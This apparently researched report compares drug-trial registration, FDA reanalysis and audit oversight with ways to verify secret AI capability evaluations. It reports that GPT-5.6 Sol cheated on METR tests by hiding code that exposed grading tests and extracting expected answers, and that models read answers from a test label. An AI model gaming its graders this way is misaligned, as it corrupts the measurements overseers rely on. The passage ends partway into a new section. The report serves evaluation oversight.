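# Checking confidential evidence: what drug regulation, trial registration and financial audit offer for secret AI evaluations

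## What an outside check of a secret test result must establish

AI developers test each new model before release, and some of those tests measure whether the model can do AI research tasks, such as finding the bug that ruined an experiment, speeding up the code that runs on a chip, or training a smaller model. Developers have said they will add safeguards when a model reaches a certain score or capability level, called a *threshold*. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for severe risks, sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for what it calls AI self-improvement.

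Outsiders usually cannot repeat the most informative of these tests. A *sealed suite* is a set of test tasks, with its scoring code and results, that the developer keeps private. The developer runs a model on each task, often several times. Each run is an *attempt*, and the full record of its commands and outputs is the *transcript*. The model works through a *harness*, the software, tools and settings that connect it to the task. The public typically sees only a percentage and perhaps a chart.

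### Why developers test models on their own past work

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's current flagship model, describes a suite of this kind, made up of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments that took experienced researchers hours to days to fix. Some tasks ask the model to rediscover misbehaviour that OpenAI's staff once found in a real experiment, without hints about what to look for. Astra scored 78.05%, which corresponds to 32 of the 41 bugs, and OpenAI placed that below its indicative threshold for High. A companion test has the model write low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware. Other tests in the same group use open-source models and public data-science competitions, so an outsider could at least attempt something similar.

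Past work makes good test material. When a colleague has already fixed a bug, for example, the answer is known, and so is roughly how many researcher-hours the fix took. Public tests become less useful as models improve. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of CORE-Bench, in which a model must rerun the code behind a published paper and reproduce its results. Scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later. Anthropic also makes the stronger claim that public benchmarks cannot reveal how much AI speeds up AI development, and that only evidence from inside the companies can. This position is convenient for a company that holds such evidence, but it is hard to fault, because outsiders don't have access to material such as OpenAI's bugs.

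Developers already base large public claims on these private measurements. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reported that OpenAI had combined its research tasks into a single self-improvement index, on which GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, scored 16.2 points higher than the model before it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced, based on the company's own measurements, that OpenAI had reached its goal of an "automated research intern".

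### Why the tasks stay private

The obvious reason to keep a test secret is to protect trade secrets. Publishing a debugging task built from a real experiment would reveal the experiment, and publishing a task about unreleased hardware would reveal details of the hardware.

Leakage happens when a test and its answers end up in the text a model learns from, much of which comes from the internet. The model may then remember the answers. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare this to an exam whose questions the student has seen in advance. ExploitBench, for example, is a public test that uses 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. Given the description of one flaw, Astra failed to exploit it, then recalled a different flaw from 2024 and used that to break in. Astra scored 100% on the test, and OpenAI warned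 that contamination may have inflated the result. OpenAI responded with a private version that contains only flaws made public after the model's training data ended.

Preventing leakage is a better reason for secrecy than protecting trade secrets. Trade secrecy protects the developer's business, and the need for it fades as the experiments become outdated. Preventing leakage keeps the test valid, so a sceptical outsider should want it too. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that outside evaluators also have test sets to protect, so the developer cannot see everything either. Publishing the tasks is therefore a poor fix, because it would let people check one result but make later ones unreliable.

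Keeping a test private does not guarantee that a model hasn't trained on its contents. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI calls a set of 60 biology questions "uncontaminated" because the company wrote it with a partner and never published it. That rules out the internet as a source of contamination. But if a company builds a test from its own code and discussions, it may also train models on that material, and only someone with access to the training data could rule that out.

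This secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to form a view. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Even specialist evaluators rely on what companies share. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure the longest software tasks GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, the model cheated so often that the estimate of 71 hours of human work, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, was useless. METR still concluded that the model had not reached OpenAI's Critical level, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

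### An invented example

This case and its numbers are invented. A developer has a sealed suite of 200 tasks taken from its researchers' past work. It runs a new model five times on each task, producing 1,000 transcripts, and the scoring code marks 380 attempts as passes. The developer reports a score of 38% against its threshold of 40%, so it releases the model without additional safeguards.

The threshold corresponds to 400 passes, so 20 more passes out of 1,000 attempts would reverse the conclusion. A drug company wants its trial to succeed, but the developer here gains from a low score, so a checker has to look hardest for errors that lower it.

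### What the checker has to find out

A checker with access to this suite must establish that the developer fixed its claim before it knew the result, that the number follows from the data, and that the records are true and complete. The checker must also give others reason to believe its findings.

The developer needs to fix the claim in advance because the same transcripts can support very different scores. If every attempt counts separately, the 380 passes give a score of 38%. If a task counts as solved when the model passes at least once in five tries, the score could be anywhere from 38%, with all the passes on 76 tasks, to 100%, with passes spread across all 200. Neither rule is dishonest, and OpenAI reports one of its security tests both ways, for a single attempt and for the best of four. It also changed how it scored ExploitBench between the GPT-5.6 and Astra cards, to match the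 public leaderboard, and told readers that the change raised scores slightly. With a sealed suite, the public learns of such a change only if the developer mentions it. So a checker wants a document dated before the results that sets out the scoring rule, the number of attempts, the harness, the threshold and what happens to attempts in which the model cheats.

Loose wording causes the same problem even when no calculation is involved. OpenAI defined its research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the same post, OpenAI reports that people intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours. Whether this performance meets the goal depends on how much direction the definition allows, and the definition sets no pass mark.

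Checking that the number follows from the data means running the scoring code again on the 1,000 results and counting. Mistakes happen even at this seemingly simple step. Less than three weeks after the Astra card came out, OpenAI revised the model's figures on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, because a misconfiguration had affected the first run. Faulty tasks are harder to spot than faulty settings. OpenAI dropped one of its older self-improvement tests after a review found problems that no model could have solved under the test conditions. Suppose ten of the 200 invented tasks are also unsolvable, say because a file is missing, so all 50 attempts on them fail. Removing those attempts raises the score from 38% to 380 out of 950, which is exactly 40%.

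Recounting doesn't help if the records are wrong. The developer may have run 1,300 attempts and kept 1,000. It may have tested an earlier version of the model than the one it released, or used a harness that cut attempts off too soon. The scoring code may have rejected correct answers, and in the invented case it would only have to do so in 20 of the 620 failures, about 3%. None of this shows up in a table of passes and fails, though some of it shows up in transcripts. In one OpenAI biology test, exactly one of five candidate proteins was a true match, which the model was not supposed to know. When OpenAI staff read the transcripts, they noticed that some versions of a model had worked this out from a label in the test's software that contained the words "single_true".

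The public cannot repeat the outside checker's work any more than it can repeat the developer's. Readers therefore need some reason to trust that the checker was competent, had real access and was free to report bad news. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, a September 2026 article in *Scientific American*, found no agreed standard for what a rigorous AI audit involves. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told him that a million documents can be as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. Checkers may also not be free to report what they find. Reuters, in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, described a contract that barred evaluators from publishing a developer's confidential information without its consent.

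A suite can satisfy all four questions and still be a bad measure of what people care about. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a brief for policymakers, asks what someone is claiming about a system, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. Fixing old bugs is different from doing new research, and OpenAI itself cautions that its small model-training task does not demonstrate an ability to run training at full scale. In its review of an Anthropic risk report, METR separated the claim from the evidence, agreeing with the report's conclusion but judging the evidence for it inadequate.

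### Who already checks confidential evidence

*Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, proposes that outside evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. Apollo notes that many of its principles come from independent auditing in other high-stakes industries. Medicine and finance have the longest experience with evidence that the public never sees.

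In drug regulation, the evidence is held by the *sponsor*, the company that runs a drug trial and submits its results to the regulator. In the United States, federal law bars a company from selling a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and the sponsor bears the burden of proof. FDA reviewers routinely receive *patient-level data*, the individual records of each trial participant rather than summary tables, and FDA inspectors can visit the clinics that ran the trial. The law also forbids FDA staff to disclose the trade secrets they read. In the European Union, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses drugs with experts from national regulators, and the European Commission then grants or refuses the licence. Both systems have leverage over sponsors because they can keep a drug off the market if its sponsor withholds evidence.

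In trial registration, the sponsor keeps the secret evidence, and the registry holds only a public, dated statement of what the trial will measure. Anyone can then check a published paper against its registry entry. The largest registry is ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US National Library of Medicine has run since 2000. In 2005, a group of leading medical journal editors began refusing to publish trials that had not been registered before enrolling their first patient. A 2007 US law requires sponsors to register most drug trials beyond the earliest phase and to post summary results, or face fines.

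US securities law requires a company that sells shares to the public to have an independent accounting firm audit its annual accounts. The company hires and pays the firm, gives it access to private records such as ledgers, contracts and bank statements, and publishes the firm's short opinion but not the records. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board inspects auditors of US-listed companies, reads the working papers behind selected audits and can fine or bar firms that fall short.

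No comparable statute backs American AI evaluators. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed in September 2026, lists independent evaluation among its four measures, but as Reuters noted, it does not say how anyone should conduct the reviews. For now, evaluators have to negotiate with the company under review over what they may examine and what they may publish.

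## Registering endpoints before the data exist

Even an evaluator with full access to a developer's records may be unable to tell whether the developer chose its scoring rule before or after seeing the score. Drug trials have the same problem, so sponsors commit to their endpoints in dated documents that others can later compare with the published results.

### What a sponsor commits to

The main document is the *protocol*, the full plan of the trial, which covers who can take part, what each group will receive, what the researchers will measure and when, and how many participants they need. In the United States, a sponsor testing a new drug sends the protocol to the FDA before the trial begins. The public may not see it for years, if ever.

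The sponsor also posts a *registry entry*, a short public record on a site such as ClinicalTrials.gov. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), a study of heart trials funded by a US government institute, lists the contents of an entry as the study's purpose, design, eligibility criteria, locations, recruitment status and outcomes. An outcome is anything the researchers measure to judge the treatment, such as deaths or blood pressure.

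The sponsor names one outcome (occasionally two or three) as the *primary endpoint*, by which it will judge the trial. The rest are secondary. A useful endpoint specifies a measure and a time. "Change in systolic blood pressure after 12 weeks" leaves the sponsor much less room for choice later than "blood pressure" does.

The sponsor still has to decide how to turn measurements into a result. For example, a tenth of the participants might drop out. Ignoring them makes the drug look better than it is if its side effects drove them away, but counting them all as failures may cause a drug that works to fail the trial. The *statistical analysis plan* settles such questions before anyone sees the results. In a double-blind trial, neither the participants nor their doctors know who is getting the drug, so statisticians sometimes finish the plan late, just before they learn which group is which.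 No plan anticipates everything, as Biogen found when it stopped two trials of its Alzheimer's drug aducanumab early and then re-analysed them.

Sponsors often have good reasons to change a trial's outcomes, such as slow recruitment or the appearance of a better measure. A sponsor can amend its registry entry, but ClinicalTrials.gov keeps the old versions with their dates. CONSORT, a set of reporting guidelines that hundreds of medical journals endorse, requires articles to disclose and explain any change to outcomes made after the trial has started. The offence, called *outcome switching*, is to report outcomes other than those named in advance without saying so.

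The last duty is to post summary results on the registry, generally within a year of the trial's completion. Without this requirement, a sponsor with a disappointing trial could avoid being accused of switching endpoints by never reporting the results.

The duties to register trials and report results came in stages. A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov and covered trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases. From 2005, medical journals refused to publish unregistered trials, which did more than the law to get sponsors to register, according to *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019). The 2007 law added the duty to report results, but the Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, an Oxford website that tracks compliance, dates its practical effect to trials due to report after January 2018.

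### Why a free choice of outcomes misleads

Suppose a drug has no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that extreme no more than 5% of the time. If they test one outcome, they have a 5% chance of a false positive. If they test ten independent outcomes, the chance that none is significant is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%.

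Half of those flukes would make the drug look harmful, and a sponsor is unlikely to make them the focus of an article. The chance of at least one false benefit across ten outcomes is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%, which is still nine times the 2.5% chance with one outcome.

Outcomes in a real trial are rarely independent. A drug that happens to show fewer heart attacks will probably show fewer deaths too, which reduces the chance of a fluke. But besides choosing among outcomes, researchers can report week 8 instead of week 12, pick out women over 60, or combine several measures. Kaplan and Irvin point out that before registration, researchers could even change the significance level or the direction of the hypothesis after the fact.

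Researchers can also correct for testing many outcomes. If they test each of ten outcomes at 0.5% instead of 5%, the chance of any false positive drops to just under 5%. Readers can judge whether a correction was needed only if they know how many outcomes the researchers measured, which a registry entry records. An article that mentions one significant outcome looks the same whether the researchers tested one or thirty.

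### Did trials change after registration?

Kaplan and Irvin looked at 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) had funded since 1970. They chose big, expensive trials because researchers almost always publish those, so unpublished failures could not distort the comparison much. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. None of the earlier trials was registered before publication, and all of the later ones were.

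Registration is an appealing explanation for this large drop. In 7 of the 30 earlier articles, the researchers did not say which outcome was primary. Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. Kaplan and Irvin argue that without registration, almost half of these trials might have been able to report a success.

Kaplan and Irvin also considered rival explanations. About 60% of trials used placebos in both periods, so a shift towards comparing drugs with effective treatments, which would make benefits harder to find, does not seem to explain the drop. Industry funding would be expected to push results upwards, and 23 of the 25 later trials had industry money or donated drugs. They were less able to rule out improvements in ordinary heart care, which leave a new drug less room to help. The institute also became more involved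 in running the trials, with a direct role in nearly 80% of the later ones. They say their design cannot show that registration caused the drop.

Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if its entry appeared before publication, which could be years after the trial began. In their table, 18 of the 25 registered trials started before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so many of them must have registered when already well under way. Registering late can still stop researchers from choosing among outcomes after they see the final results, but it is a weaker commitment than registering at the start. The study supports the idea that registration curbs researchers' free choice, but registration probably doesn't explain all of the fall from 57% to 8%, and the study doesn't show how much it does explain.

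### What happened when outsiders compared the documents

Goldacre and colleagues tested directly whether researchers reported the outcomes they had promised. Their Oxford project, COMPare, examined all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. For each trial, the team looked for a protocol dated before the trial began. If they found none, they used the last registry entry from before the start. They then searched the article for each prespecified outcome. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the article disclosed the change.

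Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had undeclared discrepancies. Authors correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 unregistered outcomes without declaring them as new, more than five per trial.

The 87% figure includes any undeclared discrepancy, so a trial that reported its primary outcome correctly but omitted one secondary measure counts the same as a trial that buried its main finding. In 13 trials (19%), at least one primary outcome was missing. Goldacre and colleagues compare this with a 2015 systematic review of 27 earlier studies, in which the median share of trials with a discrepancy on a primary outcome was 31%. Eight of those studies also checked whether switching favoured statistically significant results, and found that it did in half the trials. Switching primary outcomes, the serious form, therefore seems to affect roughly a fifth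 to a third of trials, long after registries made it easy to spot.

The team then sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of them.

| Journal | Trials checked | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16, after 150 days on average |
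| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 online, 2 of them also in print |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2, online only |

Only one trial received a formal correction of its outcomes, in the *BMJ*.

Some of the *Annals* editors' objections seemed reasonable. The editors argued that a plan can be wrong, and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". Goldacre and colleagues replied that CONSORT allows any change as long as the authors declare it. The editors also called registry entries outdated and vague, and said they relied on protocols instead. Relying on protocols would be reasonable if the public could read them, but none of the five *Annals* trials had a public protocol dating from before the trial began. When Goldacre's team asked for one, the drug company Gilead replied that it was confidential.

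The *New England Journal of Medicine* said that any interested reader could compare the article with the protocol and the registry. Goldacre's team needed between one and seven hours per trial to do this, and the journal's own editors struggled with it. In a hepatitis C trial, the registered outcome was the share of patients free of the virus four weeks *after* treatment. The article gave the share at week 4 *during* a 12-week treatment, and the editors told journalists that the two were the same. Critics with a strong incentive to find mistakes in the team's work found two among 756 discrepancies.

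COMPare's weakness is that the team did not assess whether the discrepancies changed any trial's conclusion. The *Annals* editors reviewed the articles and said they found nothing that would change the interpretation, and they may be right about those trials. But a reader cannot tell which undeclared changes are harmless, and declaring them takes only a sentence.

A companion paper, also titled *COMPare* (Goldacre et al., 2019), covers the trial researchers' replies. One group, which had tested treatments for stubborn high blood pressure, argued that it had listed every reported endpoint on the registry before anyone saw the unblinded data. This is a serious defence, because it is hard to pick outcomes that favour a drug without knowing which patients took it. But CONSORT requires authors to declare any change made after the trial begins, regardless of who had seen the data by then. Goldacre's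 team also found three conflicting sets of outcomes for this trial, from roughly the same period, in two registries and a protocol, which would let authors cite whichever set matched what they reported.

### Who can refuse

None of the five journals had to publish these trials. Their editors had the documents, or could have asked for them, and could have held back an article until the authors declared their changes. Registration allowed a handful of Oxford researchers and students to detect the switching, but they could only write letters about it. The FDA is in a stronger position because it receives the protocol and the analysis plan directly and can refuse to approve the drug.

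The FDA has made less use of its power to enforce the duty to post results. In April 2026 it announced that 29.6% of the trials highly likely to fall under the law had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov. It had sent reminders about more than 3,000 trials to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. The agency can also send a preliminary notice and then a formal notice of noncompliance, and it can fine a sponsor up to $10,000 a day for not fixing the problem within 30 days. According to Fierce Biotech's *FDA urges clinical trial sponsors to report the results of their studies*, the agency had sent 232 preliminary notices in 13 years and only eight formal ones since 2021. TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results* reported that the agency had never collected a fine.

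The FDA's rare formal notices seem to work. Acceleron Pharma published the results of an abandoned cancer drug behind a paywall in 2019, but posted them on the registry only after the FDA threatened it with penalties in 2021. Ocugen, whose dry-eye drug had missed its primary endpoints, submitted its data within the 30 days. Two cases don't prove much, and both companies may have been unusually easy to persuade. Still, it is odd that the agency has so rarely used such a simple tool. It may be starting to use it more. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reported that Duchesnay and Addex received letters in October.

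### The same freedom on a sealed suite

In the invented example, the developer counts every attempt separately and reports 38% against a threshold of 40%. The same transcripts would produce different scores under other counting rules. Suppose every task is equally hard and the attempts are independent. If a task counts as solved when any of its five attempts succeeds, the score is about 91%, because the chance of failing all five is 0.62⁵, or about 9%. If at least three attempts must succeed, the score is 28%.

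Real tasks differ in difficulty, which narrows the gap between the average and any-of-five scores. If the model passes half the tasks 66% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, the average is 38% and the any-of-five score is about 70%. The first is just below 40% and the second is well above it, so a threshold of "40% on the suite" is ambiguous until the developer says how it combines attempts.

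Repeating the whole test is another way to exploit chance. If a model's true pass rate is 42% and the threshold is 40%, a single run of 1,000 independent attempts has about a 10% chance of scoring below the threshold. A developer that runs the suite five times and reports the lowest score has about a 40% chance of getting below it. This can happen without bad faith, because a team that sees an alarming score may look hard for a misconfiguration and run the test again, but has no reason to do so after a reassuring score.

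### Two scores that depended on an open choice

The cheating that spoiled METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much one scoring rule can matter. METR estimates a *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. In some of its intermediate submissions the model hid code that exposed the tests METR would use to grade it, and in another task it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR could treat such an attempt in three ways:

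| How cheating counts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Thrown out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating is not neutral, because it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR kept its standing rule that cheating counts as failure, and it published all three numbers while calling none of them robust. A developer that reports on its own sealed suite could choose whichever treatment gave the most convenient number, and readers would never learn about the other two. METR also noted that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a developer would have to settle the wording in advance, as well as the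 treatment of cheating.

The other example concerns the harness used to run ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that test whether a model can work out the rules by playing. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% puzzled OpenAI, so its staff read through the model's attempts. They found that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record when it grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% after the company turned on two settings, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises long histories.

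The gap was wider still for GPT-6 Astra, the next flagship. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is the same for all companies' models, and 99.9% on a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features. Each is the best score from six settings for how hard the model thinks. On the Standard harness, the other five settings scored between 17.5% and 59.3%. Anyone quoting a single score for Astra was therefore choosing from a dozen.

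OpenAI reported 99.9% in its launch announcement. Press reports then compared that figure with the 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two came from different harnesses. TNW admitted in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage had made the same comparison.

OpenAI has a decent case for its settings, because customers use the model with them on. It also announced and explained the change, which in a medical journal would count as a properly declared amendment. But it made the change after seeing a disappointing score, and a developer has little reason to look for settings that lower its score. ARC Prize published both results with labels, which is probably the best anyone can do when no one has fixed the harness in advance.

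A developer has an incentive to tune its harness for a public leaderboard, but the opposite incentive on a safety test, where a strong result might trigger extra safeguards. Using a plain harness there would not look improper. A sensible registration would therefore commit the developer to run its sealed suite with a harness at least as good as the best one it uses in its products and published benchmarks.

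### What a developer would deposit

The table sets out the fields that a registration for a sealed suite would need, with the choice that each one closes off.

| Field | What the developer fixes in advance | What it could otherwise do |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, and which safeguards are switched on | Test a weaker or more cautious version than the one it releases |
| Task list | Every task with its answer and scoring code | Swap in harder tasks |
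| Exclusions | Valid reasons to drop a task or an attempt, and who decides | Drop solved tasks as leaked and keep broken ones |
| Harness | Tools, prompts, memory settings, thinking effort, time and cost limits | Leave the model short of memory or time |
| Attempts | Attempts per task, and the number of full runs | Rerun the suite until the score falls |
| Scoring rule | How attempts combine, and how cheating counts | Pick the rule that gives the lower score |
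| Threshold | The score, how the margin of error counts, and what happens if the model reaches it | Call a near miss a pass, or move the line |

Registration needs a field for model version. OpenAI gave METR both a final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and what METR calls a "railfree" version, so the name alone would not identify what was tested.

Exclusions are the hardest field to write. In the invented example, dropping ten unsolvable tasks was enough to raise the score to its threshold, but the developer can't list such tasks in advance because it would already have removed any it knew about. It can instead commit to a procedure for finding them. It could promise, for instance, that a reviewer who hasn't seen the overall score will examine every task the model never solved and a sample of those it did, applying the same test to both.

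In a double-blind trial, there is a period when data exist but nobody can tell which treatment is ahead, so researchers can still write an honest analysis plan late in the trial. A sealed suite has no such period, because the scoring code marks each attempt as soon as it ends. The developer therefore has to make its deposit before the first attempt. Even that may be too late, since a developer can run the suite on earlier versions of the model during training and learn roughly what the final one will score. The safest course is to fix the scoring rule and threshold before training starts and carry them over from one model to the next, declaring any change.

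Most of this could be public. A developer could post the number of tasks and attempts, the scoring rule, the treatment of cheating, the threshold and a general description of the harness on an open registry without revealing anything about its experiments. Any reader could then compare the entry with the system card when it came out. Goldacre's team needed up to seven hours to check a trial with a dozen or so outcomes, and checking a single score should take far less time.

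The tasks, answers and scoring code have to stay secret. The developer could deposit a copy with an outside evaluator or a government testing body, or keep the files and publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone altered them. Either method dates the deposit, but a developer could still file four versions of its plan and later produce the one that suited it, much as the blood pressure researchers could point to whichever of three sets of outcomes matched their article. To prevent this, a single registry would have to number every deposit and show the public how many exist for each model.

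Each numbered entry would also need to end with either a result or a stated reason for abandoning the test. The year that drug sponsors get to post results would be much too long, since OpenAI began releasing Astra less than three months after METR reported on GPT-5.6 Sol. Entries would have to be completed by the time the model is released.

The holder of the deposit would still need to compare the sealed part with what the developer reported, because no one else could. If the holder could not publish anything without the developer's consent, it would be in a worse position than the Oxford team, which could at least put its rejected letters on its own website. The holder would need the right to announce that the reported test did not match the deposited plan, even if it could not say which task had changed.

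## Recomputing results from raw trial data

A checker can see from a dated plan which calculation the sponsor promised to do. To find out whether the sponsor did it correctly, and whether another reasonable calculation would give the same answer, the checker needs patient-level data. FDA reviewers routinely reanalyze this data. European regulators have mostly relied on the companies' own summaries, and began a small pilot of the American approach only in 2022.

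### What a sponsor sends the FDA

A trial gathers laboratory results, doses, visit dates and side effects from many clinics. Before submitting the data, the sponsor converts them to the formats of CDISC, an organisation that sets data standards for clinical research, so reviewers don't have to learn a new layout for every drug. One format, the Study Data Tabulation Model (SDTM), is for data as the clinics collected them, and another, the Analysis Data Model (ADaM), is for data the sponsor has prepared for statistical analysis.

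Suppose a patient's systolic blood pressure is 151 at the start of a trial and 142 twelve weeks later. The SDTM files contain both readings and their dates. The ADaM files contain the change, −9, and a marker for whether the patient is included in the main analysis. A reviewer can check the −9 against the two readings and, if they doubt the marker, change it and rerun the analysis.

The sponsor also has to explain the data. A *define file* lists each variable, what it means and how the sponsor calculated it. The analysis programs, often written in the statistical language SAS, turn the datasets into the tables in the sponsor's report. Two reviewer's guides, one for each format, describe the datasets and the statistical methods. Analysts usually read the guides before they open the data, according to *Experiences of CDER Statistical Analysts with NDA/BLA reviews*, a talk in which Sun, an FDA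 analyst, gave drug companies personal advice on their submissions.

Most of the faults Sun lists are mundane. Some define files use numeric codes for measurements without explaining them. Some programs depend on *macros*, reusable blocks of code, that the sponsor forgot to include. Some sponsors put every analysis, from the primary endpoint to the exploratory subgroups, in one enormous program, so reviewers struggle to find the part they need. None of this implies bad faith, but reviewers can't check a figure unless they can trace it back to the data.

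### How reviewers rework the numbers

Sun's division works with the FDA's statistical reviewers on each application. Its analysts check the quality of the data (an obvious test is whether any patient appears twice) and help choose which clinics the agency should inspect. They then try to replicate the sponsor's results from the submitted datasets. If they can't, they send the sponsor an *information request*. In one that Sun quotes, the FDA asked the sponsor to explain, step by step, how it had calculated patients' average weekly dose and the number of side effects at each dose level, and to provide simplified code, without macros, that read only the submitted datasets.

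Replication shows that the sponsor's data and methods produce the sponsor's table, but not that the methods were sensible, so reviewers also run their own analyses. *Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, a page from an FDA handbook archived in 2009, gives the example of a medical reviewer who disagrees with the sponsor about which patients should count and reanalyzes the data using a group the reviewer has defined.

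A reviewer who recomputes a trial's result from the raw data can reverse it by counting different patients, even if the sponsor's arithmetic was correct. In an invented example, 100 patients take a drug. Of these, 20 quit because of side effects and don't improve, while 48 of the other 80 do. Another 100 patients take a placebo, and all of them finish and 50 improve. If the sponsor counts only patients who finished the treatment, 60% improved on the drug and 50% on placebo. If the reviewer counts everyone who started, 48% improved on the drug and 50% on placebo.

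When a medical reviewer's reanalysis disagrees with the sponsor's, the reviewer is likely to ask the statistical reviewer to redo the analysis too. Each specialist then writes an evaluation with a recommendation, but a division or office director, not the reviewers who recomputed the results, decides whether to approve the drug.

### Europe's reliance on summaries

EU law allows regulators to ask a company for patient-level data. But according to EMA's *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation*, companies normally submit summaries, or lists of individual patients in PDF files, which make analysis difficult.

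The EMA is running a pilot in which companies volunteer to submit structured data. The first application joined in September 2022, and ten had joined by June 2025 (Psarelli 2025, *Submission of clinical study data at EMA*). Eight were for new licences, including two for biosimilars, which are close copies of existing biological drugs. The other two were for changes to existing licences. Cancer was the most common subject, with four applications.

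EMA's interim report, *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation*, gives encouraging results from the first five applications. Of the participants surveyed, 83% saw some added value for assessing drugs, and 93% for choosing clinics to inspect. Assessors could use the data to answer some questions they would otherwise have sent to the company. They found statistical analysis most useful for complex applications and for drugs whose benefits did not clearly outweigh their risks. The extra work didn't appear to impair their assessments. However, many regulators knew little about the data standards, and the regulatory network needed more statistical programmers.

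This is fairly weak evidence. The respondents had volunteered for the pilot and based their answers on only five applications, and the 83% includes anyone who saw a benefit in at least one of five areas. A better test would measure how often the raw data changed an assessor's mind, ideally with a comparison to similar applications submitted without it.

The European Commission's proposal for new pharmaceutical legislation would require companies to submit patient-level data with every initial licence application. In June 2025 the EMA estimated that the new law would come into force in 2028 or later. Even then, the agency doesn't plan to reanalyse everything in depth. Psarelli expected it to reserve fuller statistical work for selected cases, such as complex applications and uncooperative companies. Meanwhile, the EMA has extended the pilot indefinitely, and it was still accepting volunteer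 companies in August 2026.

### Wrong sums seem to be rare

Siebert, Gaba and colleagues tried to do the reanalysis that the EMA did not (*Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency*, 2022). They took a random sample of 62 from the 292 main trials behind drugs that the EMA had endorsed between 2017 and 2019, and asked their 40 sponsors for the data. They received it for ten trials, after a median wait of 253 days.

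The most common reason for not sharing data was that a follow-up study was still running, which applied to 13 of the 52 missing trials. Confidentiality was the reason for nine. Some companies said the request lacked scientific merit, although a journal had peer-reviewed the research plan and accepted it in advance. Forty of the 52 trials belonged to companies that had a data-sharing policy.

The researcher redid the analyses from the protocol and the data, without seeing the company's report, analysis plan or code. He reached the same conclusions as the original analyses for all ten trials, across 23 primary outcomes. Five of them needed a second pass, in which he could consult the company's plan and correct his analysis where it differed.

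Some of the discrepancies were the checkers' own mistakes. In a trial of the antidepressant esketamine, the researcher included six patients whom the company had never randomised. In a trial of the multiple sclerosis drug cladribine, he counted one patient twice because the clinic had screened that person twice. The reviewer's guide explained the duplicate, but Siebert's team didn't have it.

The ten-out-of-ten result suggests that large drug companies usually calculate their primary endpoints correctly, but the sample is small and probably biased, since a company that doubts its own results has good reason to refuse. Even in a random sample of ten, a true failure rate of 26% would produce no failures about one time in twenty. When reanalysis has overturned a result, the cause has usually been something other than arithmetic.

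### Missing trials and changed methods

The best-known comparison of the FDA's results with published ones is *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), by Erick Turner's group. The researchers obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, and looked for the matching journal articles.

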